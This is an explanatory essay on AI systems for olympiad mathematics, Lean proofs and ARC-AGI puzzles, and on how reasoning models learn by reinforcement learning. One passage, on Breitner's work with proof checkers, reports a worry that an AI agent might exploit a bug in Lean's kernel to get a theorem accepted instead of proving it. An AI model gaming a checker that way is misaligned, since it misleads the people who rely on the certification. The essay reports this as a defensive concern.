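*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which divides the steps of a proof between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine applies handwritten rules about points, angles and lengths, and adds every fact that follows until it reaches the theorem or runs out of new facts. If it runs out, the language model proposes an extra point and the engine starts again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model adds the midpoint of the third side. This divides the triangle into two smaller ones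 with matching sides, and the engine can finish the proof.

The researchers trained the model without human proofs. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, used the engine to derive their consequences, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Proofs that used a point the theorem didn't mention gave the model examples of useful points to add. The process produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which used such points.

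The researchers tested several combinations on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Engine with algebraic rules added | 14 |
| The same, with extra points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same, with extra points from human-written rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry: the same, with extra points from the trained model | 25 |

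GPT-4 working alone solved none of the problems. The trained model accounts for 11 of the 25 solutions, more than any other single addition, but people wrote the engine that accounts for the other 14. People also designed the language for stating the problems, and it covered only 75 per cent of the olympiad's non-combinatorial geometry problems.

Part of the next version's progress also came from changes made by hand. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues extended the language to cover moving objects and linear equations of angles and distances. Scientific American reported that AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84 per cent of the olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 54 per cent for the first version. Some of that increase comes from problems that the old language didn't cover, so that part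 isn't evidence about deep learning.

### AlphaProof and the proof language Lean

Other branches of mathematics need a more general language. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before it. Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A position consists of the facts established so far and the goals that remain. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof by one step, such as simplifying an expression. A network with three billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need.

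The selection formula is nearly the same as AlphaZero's, except that *Q* measures closeness to the end of the proof. It equals a discount factor, *γ*, raised to the power of one less than the estimated number of remaining steps. If *γ* were 0.9, a tactic that leaves one step would score 1, and one that leaves ten steps would score about 0.39. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search first tries the part that looks hardest, because the whole attempt fails if any part remains unproved.

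Go always begins from the same empty board, so AlphaZero could generate its own training games without limit. A prover needs a supply of different theorems. The researchers had a version of Google's language model Gemini translate about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. The translator's first attempt was right on only 60 per cent of 50 representative olympiad problems. These errors did little harm to training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The network trained on the steps of every proof or disproof that Lean confirmed.

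More search and more training both helped. On past olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2 per cent with two minutes of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 43.7 per cent with twelve hours. For harder problems, it generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each one, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and trained on those before trying the original again. This raised the score to 58.3 per cent, using 500 chip-days per problem. The fully trained network solved about 30 per cent with only 300 simulations, a score that earlier versions did not reach even with vastly more search.

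At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, which earns a silver medal and is one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, whereas contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini supplied hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

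### General language models overtake the specialists

At the 2025 olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think and a system from OpenAI reached gold-medal level, according to the article *AlphaProof at the IMO*. Both were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or experts to translate the problems. When *Nature* published the AlphaProof paper that November, the paper's remark that the olympiad was still out of reach for language models was out of date.

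Language models then learned to write Lean as well. By October 2026, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues were calling AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check their own papers in Lean.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's language model, Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, and that Alpöge released only the code because written versions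 ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The proof goes well beyond what AlphaProof could do. Hubert and colleagues noted that contest problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, while research has to keep extending the library. Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, so those 17 million lines contain everything else the argument needed.

### What the checker contributes

An exact checker can help find a proof, train the system that finds it, or certify the result. These uses have different consequences for the two prosaic theses.

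AlphaProof uses a proof checker during its search. It runs each suggested tactic in Lean, discards the invalid ones and merges those that lead to the same position. The 2025 gold medals show that a system can solve olympiad problems without checking during the search. Such checking may matter more for long proofs, where it can confirm each part before other parts depend on it. It is unclear how much the Riemann proof relied on this, and Alpöge's guidance makes it harder to tell.

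In training, an exact checker provides a score that the network can't raise with a persuasive but wrong answer. AlphaProof's main training depended on this. A language model that writes proofs in English may also owe some of its skill to machine-marked exercises, so checkers may have contributed to its results even if it works without one in a contest. Such training still fits the broad thesis easily, because the checker supplies rewards for reinforcement learning.

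Certification has become the most visible contribution because nobody can read 17 million lines. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the day after its release. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran the checks on all 175,187 files and also found no errors.

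Using several checkers guards against mistakes in the kernel itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had seen no agent try this without being asked. Breitner built a new checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and the communities used it on the Riemann proof.

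Certification covers only what the Lean code states. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, warns that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on them. Buzzard estimated in the post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), that the code did not state the paper's main theorem in about 38 of 290 cases. A written proof and its Lean version can also differ. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September and wrote its results in Lean. Torres cites a later paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved,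 but the Lean check does not establish that the written argument is correct.

Certification gives people reason to trust a result but doesn't make the system that produced it more capable. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid if nobody had checked it, though mathematicians would have little reason to believe it.

### An existing method, in domains with exact rules

AlphaZero falls within the broad thesis under the placement questions. Its knowledge of how to play well comes from gradient descent, its tree search and rules already existed, and it gets stronger with more training. Combining a network with a tree search counts as a known method even if only methods that existed when Christiano defined prosaic AGI qualify, because AlphaGo used that combination to beat Lee Sedol eight months before Christiano's essay.

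AlphaZero's training loop is a less clear case, because DeepMind published it a year after the essay, but its parts were older. Policy iteration dates from 1960, and in 2014 Guo and colleagues trained a network on the results of a tree search for Atari games, though the search itself didn't use the network. A programmer in 2016 could have combined the two in code, so the loop passes Christiano's test.

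AlphaProof fits the broad thesis for the same reasons. AlphaGeometry is a mixed case because so much of its score comes from rules that people wrote for one subject.

These specialised systems provide little evidence for the narrow thesis. AlphaZero contains no language model, and AlphaGeometry's model is small and was trained only on artificial geometry problems. AlphaProof's network was first trained the way a language model is, but a handwritten search controls it. The results of 2025 and 2026 support the narrow thesis, because general language models produced the gains. In the Riemann proof, Lean is an exact tool outside the model, roughly as the solver was in Kautz's demonstration. These results also count against Chollet's view that a discrete search should be the outer structure, at least in mathematics, where exact search should have the greatest advantage.

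Critics of both theses can reply that all these successes come from closed domains, where exact rules determine what each step does and whether the final result is right. Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules first among the things AlphaGo Zero's makers supplied. Without it, the program couldn't work out what position a move leads to, and its simulations would be useless. Trinh and colleagues say that applying AlphaGeometry's method to another subject would require, among other things, a formal version of the subject and a symbolic engine for it, which takes deep expertise to build. No such engine exists for most of what people do at work. A manager, for example, can't simulate a negotiation many times and get the true outcome of each version.

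The reply is right about AlphaZero's kind of search, so success at Go or geometry is weak evidence that the same design could reach general AI. The reply applies less to the language models that won gold in 2025, which had no exact simulator or checker during the contest. But mathematics has definite right answers, which makes it unusually easy to mark attempts during training. Results in mathematics can't settle whether this kind of training also makes a model better at running a school, where people disagree about what counts as success and may have to wait years to see it.

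## Language models that write programs for an interpreter to test

Checking a program against examples is easier than checking a proof in Lean because nobody has to translate the problem first. An interpreter, the software that runs code in a language such as Python, executes the program on each example input, and a simple comparison shows whether the output is right. Language models can already write Python, so a researcher can use one to search for programs without designing a DSL or training a special network to guide the search.

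### Greenblatt's system

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, built such a search for the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024, using OpenAI's model GPT-4o. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Greenblatt's account of the system, describes these steps for each puzzle:

1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as an image and as text, together with handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning. It reasons about what the rule might be and writes a Python program to carry it out. The system repeats this about 5,000 times.
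2. An interpreter runs each program on the example inputs, of which there are usually three.
3. The system picks the 12 failed programs whose outputs came closest to the correct grids. It shows GPT-4o what each one produced and what it should have produced, and asks for a corrected version. It collects about 3,000 corrections in all.
4. Every program that gets all the examples right produces a grid for the test input. The system submits the grids on which the most programs agree.

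The vote matters because a wrong program can fit all the examples by luck. In the L-shape puzzle described earlier, a program that turned the shape instead of mirroring it would pass if the first pair were the only example. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens with a similar system. About 9 per cent of the programs that fitted the examples gave the wrong answer on the test grid. Roughly half of these errors occurred on puzzles where most of the programs that fitted the examples were right, so a vote would remove them.

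The corrections saved much computing. Without them, 5,120 programs per puzzle solved 37 per cent of the test puzzles. Adding 3,040 corrections raised the score to 50 per cent. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50 per cent with new programs alone would have taken about 100,000 per puzzle, even with the best prompt.

### Scores on different sets of puzzles

People quote several scores for this system, because Greenblatt and the contest's organisers tested it on different puzzles and under different rules.

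| Puzzles | Guesses allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 public training puzzles, held back during development | 3 | 72% |
| 100 public evaluation puzzles | 3 | 50% |
| The same 100 evaluation puzzles | 2 | 48% |
| Public evaluation set, leaderboard entry | 2 | 42% |
| 100 semi-private puzzles, leaderboard entry | 2 | 43% |

The 72 per cent score is higher because the training puzzles are easier than the others. The commonly quoted 43 per cent is the score on the semi-private puzzles, which the organisers never published but which commercial models receive during testing. Greenblatt used fewer programs for that leaderboard entry than for the 50 per cent result. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports the leaderboard scores.

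GPT-4o solved only 9 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles and 5 per cent of the semi-private ones when the organisers asked it directly for the answer. The rest of the score came from the loop of writing, testing and correcting programs. Some readers suspected that GPT-4o had seen the public puzzles in training. However, the score with the loop did not drop on the semi-private set, as it should have if memorised solutions had produced it.

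Comparing scores across puzzle sets had already misled Greenblatt once. Greenblatt first claimed a record in the post by comparing 50 per cent on public puzzles with the previous best system's 34 per cent on private ones. That system had also scored over 50 per cent on the public puzzles, and Greenblatt accepted the correction.

### Why accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of programs

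Let *p* be the chance that a single program solves a given puzzle. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

which gives very different results for puzzles of different difficulty:

| Chance that one program is right | At least one success in 2,048 | At least one success in 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
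| 1 in 1,000 | 87% | 98% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 40% | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Doubling the number of programs, *k*, helps most on puzzles where *p*, the chance that a single program is correct, is close to 1/*k*. It does little for the easiest puzzles, which the system would probably have solved anyway, and almost nothing for the hardest. Because a benchmark contains puzzles of every difficulty, each doubling lets the system solve some harder ones. If about as many puzzles have a *p* between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, and so on, then each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points, and accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of *k*.

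Greenblatt found that the score rose by about three percentage points with each doubling of the number of uncorrected programs. He estimated that the full system would need about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70 per cent.

ARC Prize, Chollet and Knoop's organisation, considered this brute force. Its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes that blind searches produce similar curves. Beating the benchmark by brute force would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, whereas a person considers a handful of possible rules. *ARC Prize 2024* estimates that such a search would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. It also says that searches guided by deep learning had not clearly beaten blind ones, since both scored in the 40s with similar computing budgets.

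The objection is right that a straight line on a logarithmic scale can't distinguish an intelligent search from a blind one, because the formula holds for any source of programs. But a search's success also depends on *p*, and GPT-4o's *p* was far higher than chance. Greenblatt pointed out that picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would solve nothing. The programmers of the blind searches raised *p* by writing operations specifically for these puzzles.

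Greenblatt used this point against Chollet's claim that language models learn nothing while people are using them. He argued that if solving half of the puzzles requires some learning on the spot, and choosing among a few thousand programs is too crude to count as learning, then GPT-4o must have learned something as it read the examples.

Greenblatt also supplied some of the knowledge himself, by spending six days improving the prompts and finding better ways to show the grids as text. The system reached 37 per cent with 5,120 programs. With his simplest prompt, it would have needed about 43,000, and so about eight times as much computing.

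The strongest evidence against the brute-force objection came from newer models. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) gave several models one attempt at writing a program for each public evaluation puzzle. GPT-4.1 solved 8 per cent, and Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38.25 per cent, close to what Greenblatt's leaderboard entry had achieved on the same set with thousands of programs per puzzle. Some of the gain may come from training on the public puzzles, but a blind search can't improve like this unless somebody rewrites its operations.

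### Searching with a score

In many useful problems, a program gets a score, such as the length of a delivery route, rather than passing or failing a set of examples. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, apply the same loop to such problems. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores the results. The runner-up in the 2020 ARC contest also evolved programs, but changed them at random instead of using a language model.

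FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2024, found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, where lines wrap around the edges. The previous record was 496. Researchers used AlphaEvolve to obtain new results on how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists practical applications, including data-centre scheduling and circuit design.

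Other groups can reproduce the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. This suggests that the method is well understood and doesn't depend on anything only Google has.

### SOAR: training on the search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve leave the language model's weights unchanged, so even a long search does not make the model better at writing programs. AlphaZero had shown that a system can improve by training on the results of its own search. Pourcel and colleagues applied this idea to program writing with a system called SOAR.

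SOAR first runs a search much like Greenblatt's, with 3,000 new programs and 3,000 corrections per puzzle. It then uses gradient descent to train the model on what the search produced and searches again with the improved model.

Most programs fail, but SOAR can learn from those too. A program that produces the wrong grids for one puzzle is still a correct solution to another puzzle whose answers are those grids. In the L-shape example, a program that mirrors and copies the shape but does not turn it red solves a puzzle in which the shape stays blue. SOAR relabels failed programs as solutions to the puzzles they do solve and adds them to the training data. In one test on the training puzzles, a model solved 29.3 per cent before training, 34.7 per cent after training on correct programs only, and 36.5 per cent after training on a relabelled mixture of its best and worst programs.

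The main results are for the 400 public evaluation puzzles:

| Size of language model | One program | Search without training | Search after SOAR's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 1.00% | 14.25% | 36.25% |
| 32 billion | 1.50% | 25.25% | 44.38% |
| 123 billion | 2.50% | 26.25% | 45.50% |

The two right-hand columns use the same number of programs per puzzle, so the improvement between them comes from changes to the model's weights. More searching would not have produced it, because the untrained 7-billion-weight model stopped improving after about 5,200 programs. That plateau also shows that a straight line like Greenblatt's can flatten early.

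The term "self-improving" overstates how much the smallest model improved on its own. It reached 19.9 per cent when it trained only on its own programs, and 33 per cent when it trained on programs found by all five models in the study, including the larger ones. The rest of its gain came from two rounds of practice on the evaluation puzzles without their answers. SOAR's best-known score, 52 per cent, also comes from all five models, by a vote among them.

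### Refinement loops

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) called the refinement loop the defining theme of the 2025 contest. They apply the term to any process that repeatedly uses feedback to improve a program slightly. The program can be Python code, English instructions or a network's weights. Jeremy Berman's entry, for example, evolved solutions in English, which a language model has to carry out because an ordinary interpreter can't run them.

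The organisers tested a refinement loop that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, the loop raised the model's score from 31 to 54 per cent and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The model's weights stayed the same, so the gain came from the code around the model. That code was specific to the puzzles, as were the other refinement loops the organisers had seen. However, the organisers expected AI companies to build general versions into their products.

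### Adjusting weights instead of writing programs

Greenblatt's result started an argument about whether to call it neurosymbolic. Chollet applied the term to any language model with a code interpreter. Greenblatt replied that if the term is that broad, the claim that AI needs neurosymbolic methods says little, since human programmers also do much worse without an interpreter. Another reader proposed that neurosymbolic methods would be unnecessary if a language model could score highly by taking the puzzles as prompts and returning the finished grids. Several systems that output grids directly are relevant to this question.

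In test-time training, the system makes many variants of one puzzle's example pairs, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours. It adjusts a language model's weights on these variants by gradient descent, and the adjusted model predicts the missing grid. Each puzzle gets its own adjusted copy of the model. Jack Cole had used this method before the 2024 contest. The ARChitects team, which won that contest, used it with a model of eight billion weights to score 53.5 per cent on the private puzzles. The 2025 winners, NVARC, built on the ARChitects' work and scored 24 per cent on the harder private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at about $0.20 per puzzle.

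According to *ARC Prize 2024*, no model that predicted grids with fixed weights had scored above 11 per cent. The paper by Li and colleagues, however, describes one that scored 18 per cent on the private puzzles without test-time training. Test-time training clearly helps, but by less than the organisers' figure suggests.

Li and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, is the most direct comparison of the two approaches. The researchers trained two copies of the same eight-billion-weight language model, one to write programs (induction) and the other to predict grids (transduction). To train both, they wrote programs for 100 puzzles by hand, later adding 60 more, and had language models remix these into as many as 400,000 new puzzles.

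On the public evaluation puzzles, the program writer solved 38 per cent with 20,000 programs per puzzle. The grid predictor solved 29 per cent with fixed weights and 43 per cent with test-time training and a better way of choosing among its answers. A combined system, which used the predicted grid only when no program fitted the examples, solved 56.75 per cent, close to the average person's 60.2 per cent. Program writers retrained from different random starting weights solved roughly the same puzzles as each other, and so did retrained grid predictors, so the difference in which puzzles the two kinds of model solve isn't due to chance.

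The program writer's score depended heavily on the number of tries. The private test limited computing, so the researchers cut the program writer to fewer than 400 programs per puzzle, and it solved only 4 per cent. This fits the formula above, since with a small *k* it is likely to solve only the puzzles with a high *p*. The grid predictor solved 18 per cent on the same test, and the two combined solved 19 per cent.

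These results suggest that a system can solve many of the puzzles without writing a program, but that writing programs helps. Li and colleagues doubted that a cleverer program search or more training data for the grid predictor would be enough, and called for systems that interweave the two approaches. Programs also contributed indirectly to the grid predictor's success, because its training puzzles came from running Python code.

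### Two very small networks

The Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC, the two small networks mentioned earlier, also adjust their weights to fit the puzzles, but neither starts from a language model.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only two layers. Its inputs are the puzzle, its current answer, and a set of numbers used as scratch paper. It revises the scratch numbers six times, then updates the answer once. Repeating this cycle many times substitutes for the additional layers of a much deeper network. The model scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. A similar network trained on 1,000 examples solved 87.4 per cent of a set of extremely difficult Sudokus.

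The repeated revision seems to matter less on ARC than the design suggests. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that a public copy of the model, which scored about 40 per cent, had already reached 38.25 per cent after the first of its four rounds. Much of the performance came from voting across the model's answers to 1,000 rotated, shifted or recoloured versions of each puzzle. When the model answered only the original version, its score fell to 29.25 per cent.

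They also found that the model relied completely on a label identifying each puzzle. The model trains on example pairs from every puzzle, including those in the evaluation set, and learns a list of numbers for each puzzle's label. When the researchers gave it a wrong or blank label, it solved nothing. The model therefore can't attempt a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples. The researchers suggest that the label may retrieve a stored "program" for the puzzle, which the rest of the network then carries out. If so, the model contains something like programs, but gradient descent produced them.

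CompressARC, described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), starts a new network with random weights for every puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. The method is based on the idea that the shortest program that prints all the known grids and a grid for the missing one will probably get the missing grid right, because a short program has to use the puzzle's rule. Searching for the shortest program would take impossibly long.

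Liao and Gu therefore fix the outline of the program and leave only certain numbers open. In this outline, a network turns random noise into a complete set of grids. Apart from a constant, the program's length is then approximately

*length* = *D* + *E*

where *D* is the information needed to specify this puzzle's input to the network, measured by how far it departs from pure noise, and *E* is the information needed to correct the network's mistakes on the known grids. The missing grid doesn't count towards *E*, so the network can fill it with whatever makes the whole description short. Both quantities vary smoothly with the open numbers, so gradient descent can reduce them.

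In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to whether they lie at the top, bottom, left or right of the grid. After training, Liao and Gu examined the network's input and found a table matching colours to directions, along with the positions of the lines between the boxes.

CompressARC solved only 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. It solved 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, while a more standard network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75 per cent. Much of the difference comes from human design. Liao and Gu built the network to treat rotated, reflected and colour-swapped versions of a puzzle alike, and gave it operations such as shifting a grid by one cell. In Chollet's terms, they supplied a lot of prior knowledge, as did the people who wrote the brute-force programs.

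The table below compares the systems on ARC-AGI-1. The public and private puzzles differ in difficulty, so small differences between rows mean little.

| System | Output | Weights | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's system | Python program | Undisclosed | 43% | Semi-private |
| SOAR, best single model | Python program | 123 billion | 45.5% | Public |
| Li and colleagues, induction | Python program | 8 billion | 38% | Public |
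| Li and colleagues, transduction | Grid | 8 billion | 43% | Public |
| The ARChitects | Grid | 8 billion | 53.5% | Private |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Grid | 7 million | 44.6% | Public |
| CompressARC | Grid | 76,000 | 20% | Public |

The systems that wrote programs had no clear advantage over those that didn't. None of the grid predictors here scored high enough to pass the reader's test, though reasoning models such as o3 later came much closer. But the grid predictors adapt to new puzzles by gradient descent, which is evidence against the view that only a discrete search can do so.

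### Placing the program writers and the tiny networks

Language models that write programs fit the broad thesis. Their skill at writing code comes from gradient descent, the interpreter is ordinary software, and SOAR shows that further training improves the results. The loop isn't new either. Pourcel and colleagues trace the practice of evolving programs to John Koza's work in the early 1990s, and the use of neural networks to guide program search to a 2016 paper.

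How far these systems support the narrow thesis depends on how much of their success comes from the language model. The model accounts for much of that success and nearly all of the improvement over time. Greenblatt's loop raised GPT-4o from 9 to 42 per cent on the public puzzles, but the same kind of loop took a model with seven billion weights only to 14.25 per cent, and training that model more than doubled its score. Python interpreters have also changed little since 2024, while the share of puzzles that a leading model solves with its first program has grown several-fold. This supports the version of the narrow thesis that allows a harness.

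As with the mathematical systems, the support extends only to work that a computer can check. *ARC Prize 2025* gives two conditions under which current reasoning systems can reliably automate a task: the training data must cover the subject well, and the system must receive feedback it can verify. A program loop meets the second condition only where somebody can supply examples or write an evaluator.

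The tiny networks support the broad thesis in a different way. They learn by gradient descent and run no discrete search, yet they solve puzzles that Chollet designed to defeat deep learning. It is less clear that they benefit from scale. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that doubling the number of layers, with fewer repetitions to keep computation similar, cut the Sudoku score from 87.4 to 79.5 per cent, probably because the larger network memorised its few examples. More repetitions helped only up to a point. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several later variants, so researchers are still changing the design, and nobody has shown that it works beyond puzzles on small grids.

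These networks contain no language model, so they don't support the narrow thesis. They don't refute it either, because the thesis is only that scaling language models is enough to reach general AI, which could be true even if much smaller networks offered another route. Liao and Gu present CompressARC as a challenge to a different assumption, that intelligence requires massive pretraining.

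## Reasoning models that search and build symbolic models themselves

Ordinary code ran the search in Greenblatt's system and in SOAR, whereas a reasoning model does much of the searching inside its chain of thought. It proposes an idea, works through it, finds a mistake and tries something else, all in text that a single neural network writes. OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known model of this kind, in September 2024. Its successor o3 followed in December and did far better on ARC-AGI-1 than any earlier language model.

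### How reinforcement learning lengthens a chain of thought

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. A long calculation doesn't fit into one step, but the model can write down intermediate results and read them back later. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, serves as working memory, and a longer chain lets the model do more computation on a problem.

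Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use this memory without showing it examples of good reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by repeating four steps:

1. The model receives a question whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem or a programming exercise with tests.
2. It writes 16 separate attempts, each with its own chain of thought and final answer.
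3. A program marks the final answers. It gives no marks for the steps in between.
4. Gradient descent makes the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group. An attempt with reward *r* gets the weight

(*r* − *m*) / *s*

where *m* is the average reward of the 16 attempts and *s* is their standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1 and four of the 16 are right, then *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets a weight of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so the questions have to suit its current ability.

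If an attempt happens to include a check that catches an error in an earlier step, it is more likely to end in the right answer, so training makes checking more common. Checking takes more text, so the chains grow longer. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) show R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length rising together during training. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) describes a crude form of this in a similar training run that went on for too long, where the model began to write "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain.

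OpenAI has published less about o1. In its announcement, the company said that the model learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when stuck. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, OpenAI's researchers described backtracking and self-correction as abilities that emerged when the model had more time to think. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Interconnects said that a model trained on its own chains of thought could do better than one trained on chains written by people.

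### o3's scores and Chollet's explanation

GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 when it answered directly. In December 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the number of attempts and tokens in each test, from which the length of an average attempt follows:

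| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per attempt | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

OpenAI had trained this version on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the training contributed to the score.

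Chollet had argued that language models could retrieve stored programs but not combine them into a new one. He now wrote that o3 had fixed this. In his account, each chain of thought is a program in ordinary language, which the model both writes and carries out. Given a new puzzle, o3 searches possible chains for one that works, using what it learned in training to identify promising ones. He speculated that a second model judged the chains and that the search might resemble the tree search in AlphaZero.

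This made o3 a success for the combination he had recommended, though he noted two differences from what he had meant. o3's programs were instructions in English, which only a language model can carry out or judge, and it may misjudge them on unfamiliar problems, whereas an interpreter can run a Python program and show that it fails. He also believed that o3 depended on chains of thought written or labelled by people, while AlphaZero learned from its own games.

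The second difference was probably smaller than Chollet thought. His account of it conflicts with the OpenAI researcher's remark about human-written chains of thought, and R1-Zero soon showed that a model could learn to reason from grades on its answers alone.

### Is a chain of thought a program?

A program is a set of steps that a machine can carry out without further judgement, that gives the same result each time, and that works on inputs its author never saw. A chain of thought may contain a program. For the L-shape puzzle described earlier, the sentence "crop the grid to the shape, mirror it, turn it red and put a copy to the right" is one, because a reader could apply it to any new grid.

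Most of a chain of thought consists of guesses, dead ends and remarks about particular cells, so it is closer to a programmer's notes than to the finished program. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from June 2025, uses a looser definition and counts a complete chain as a program because it turns a model and a prompt into an answer. But any text that a model writes before answering does that, including a wrong explanation, so meeting this definition doesn't show that reasoning models do something new.

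The model also carries out its instructions less reliably than an interpreter does. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas took a puzzle that the small model o1-mini could solve and doubled every row and column. o1-mini then failed consistently, though the rule was about as hard as before. A Python program that mirrors a grid works equally well on a grid twice the size. anokas blamed the difficulty of reading large grids as long strings of digits, so the model may have found the right rule and then applied it badly. Later models handle much larger grids, but they are still not guaranteed to execute each step correctly.

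### Does o3 contain a separate search?

The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese called the o-series "just" large language models, trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with clear goals. The forum post *o3* quotes a statement attributing o3's power to "further scaling up RL beyond o1".

Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) argues that this is enough to explain the scores. The newsletter at first suspected that o1 used a tree search, but later concluded that o3 could write many independent chains and submit the most common answer. The token counts fit this account, since attempts on the semi-private puzzles were equally long at both settings. The extra computing power therefore went to more attempts rather than a deeper search within each one. Greenblatt's system also relied on thousands of attempts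 and a vote, but it could first discard the programs that failed the examples.

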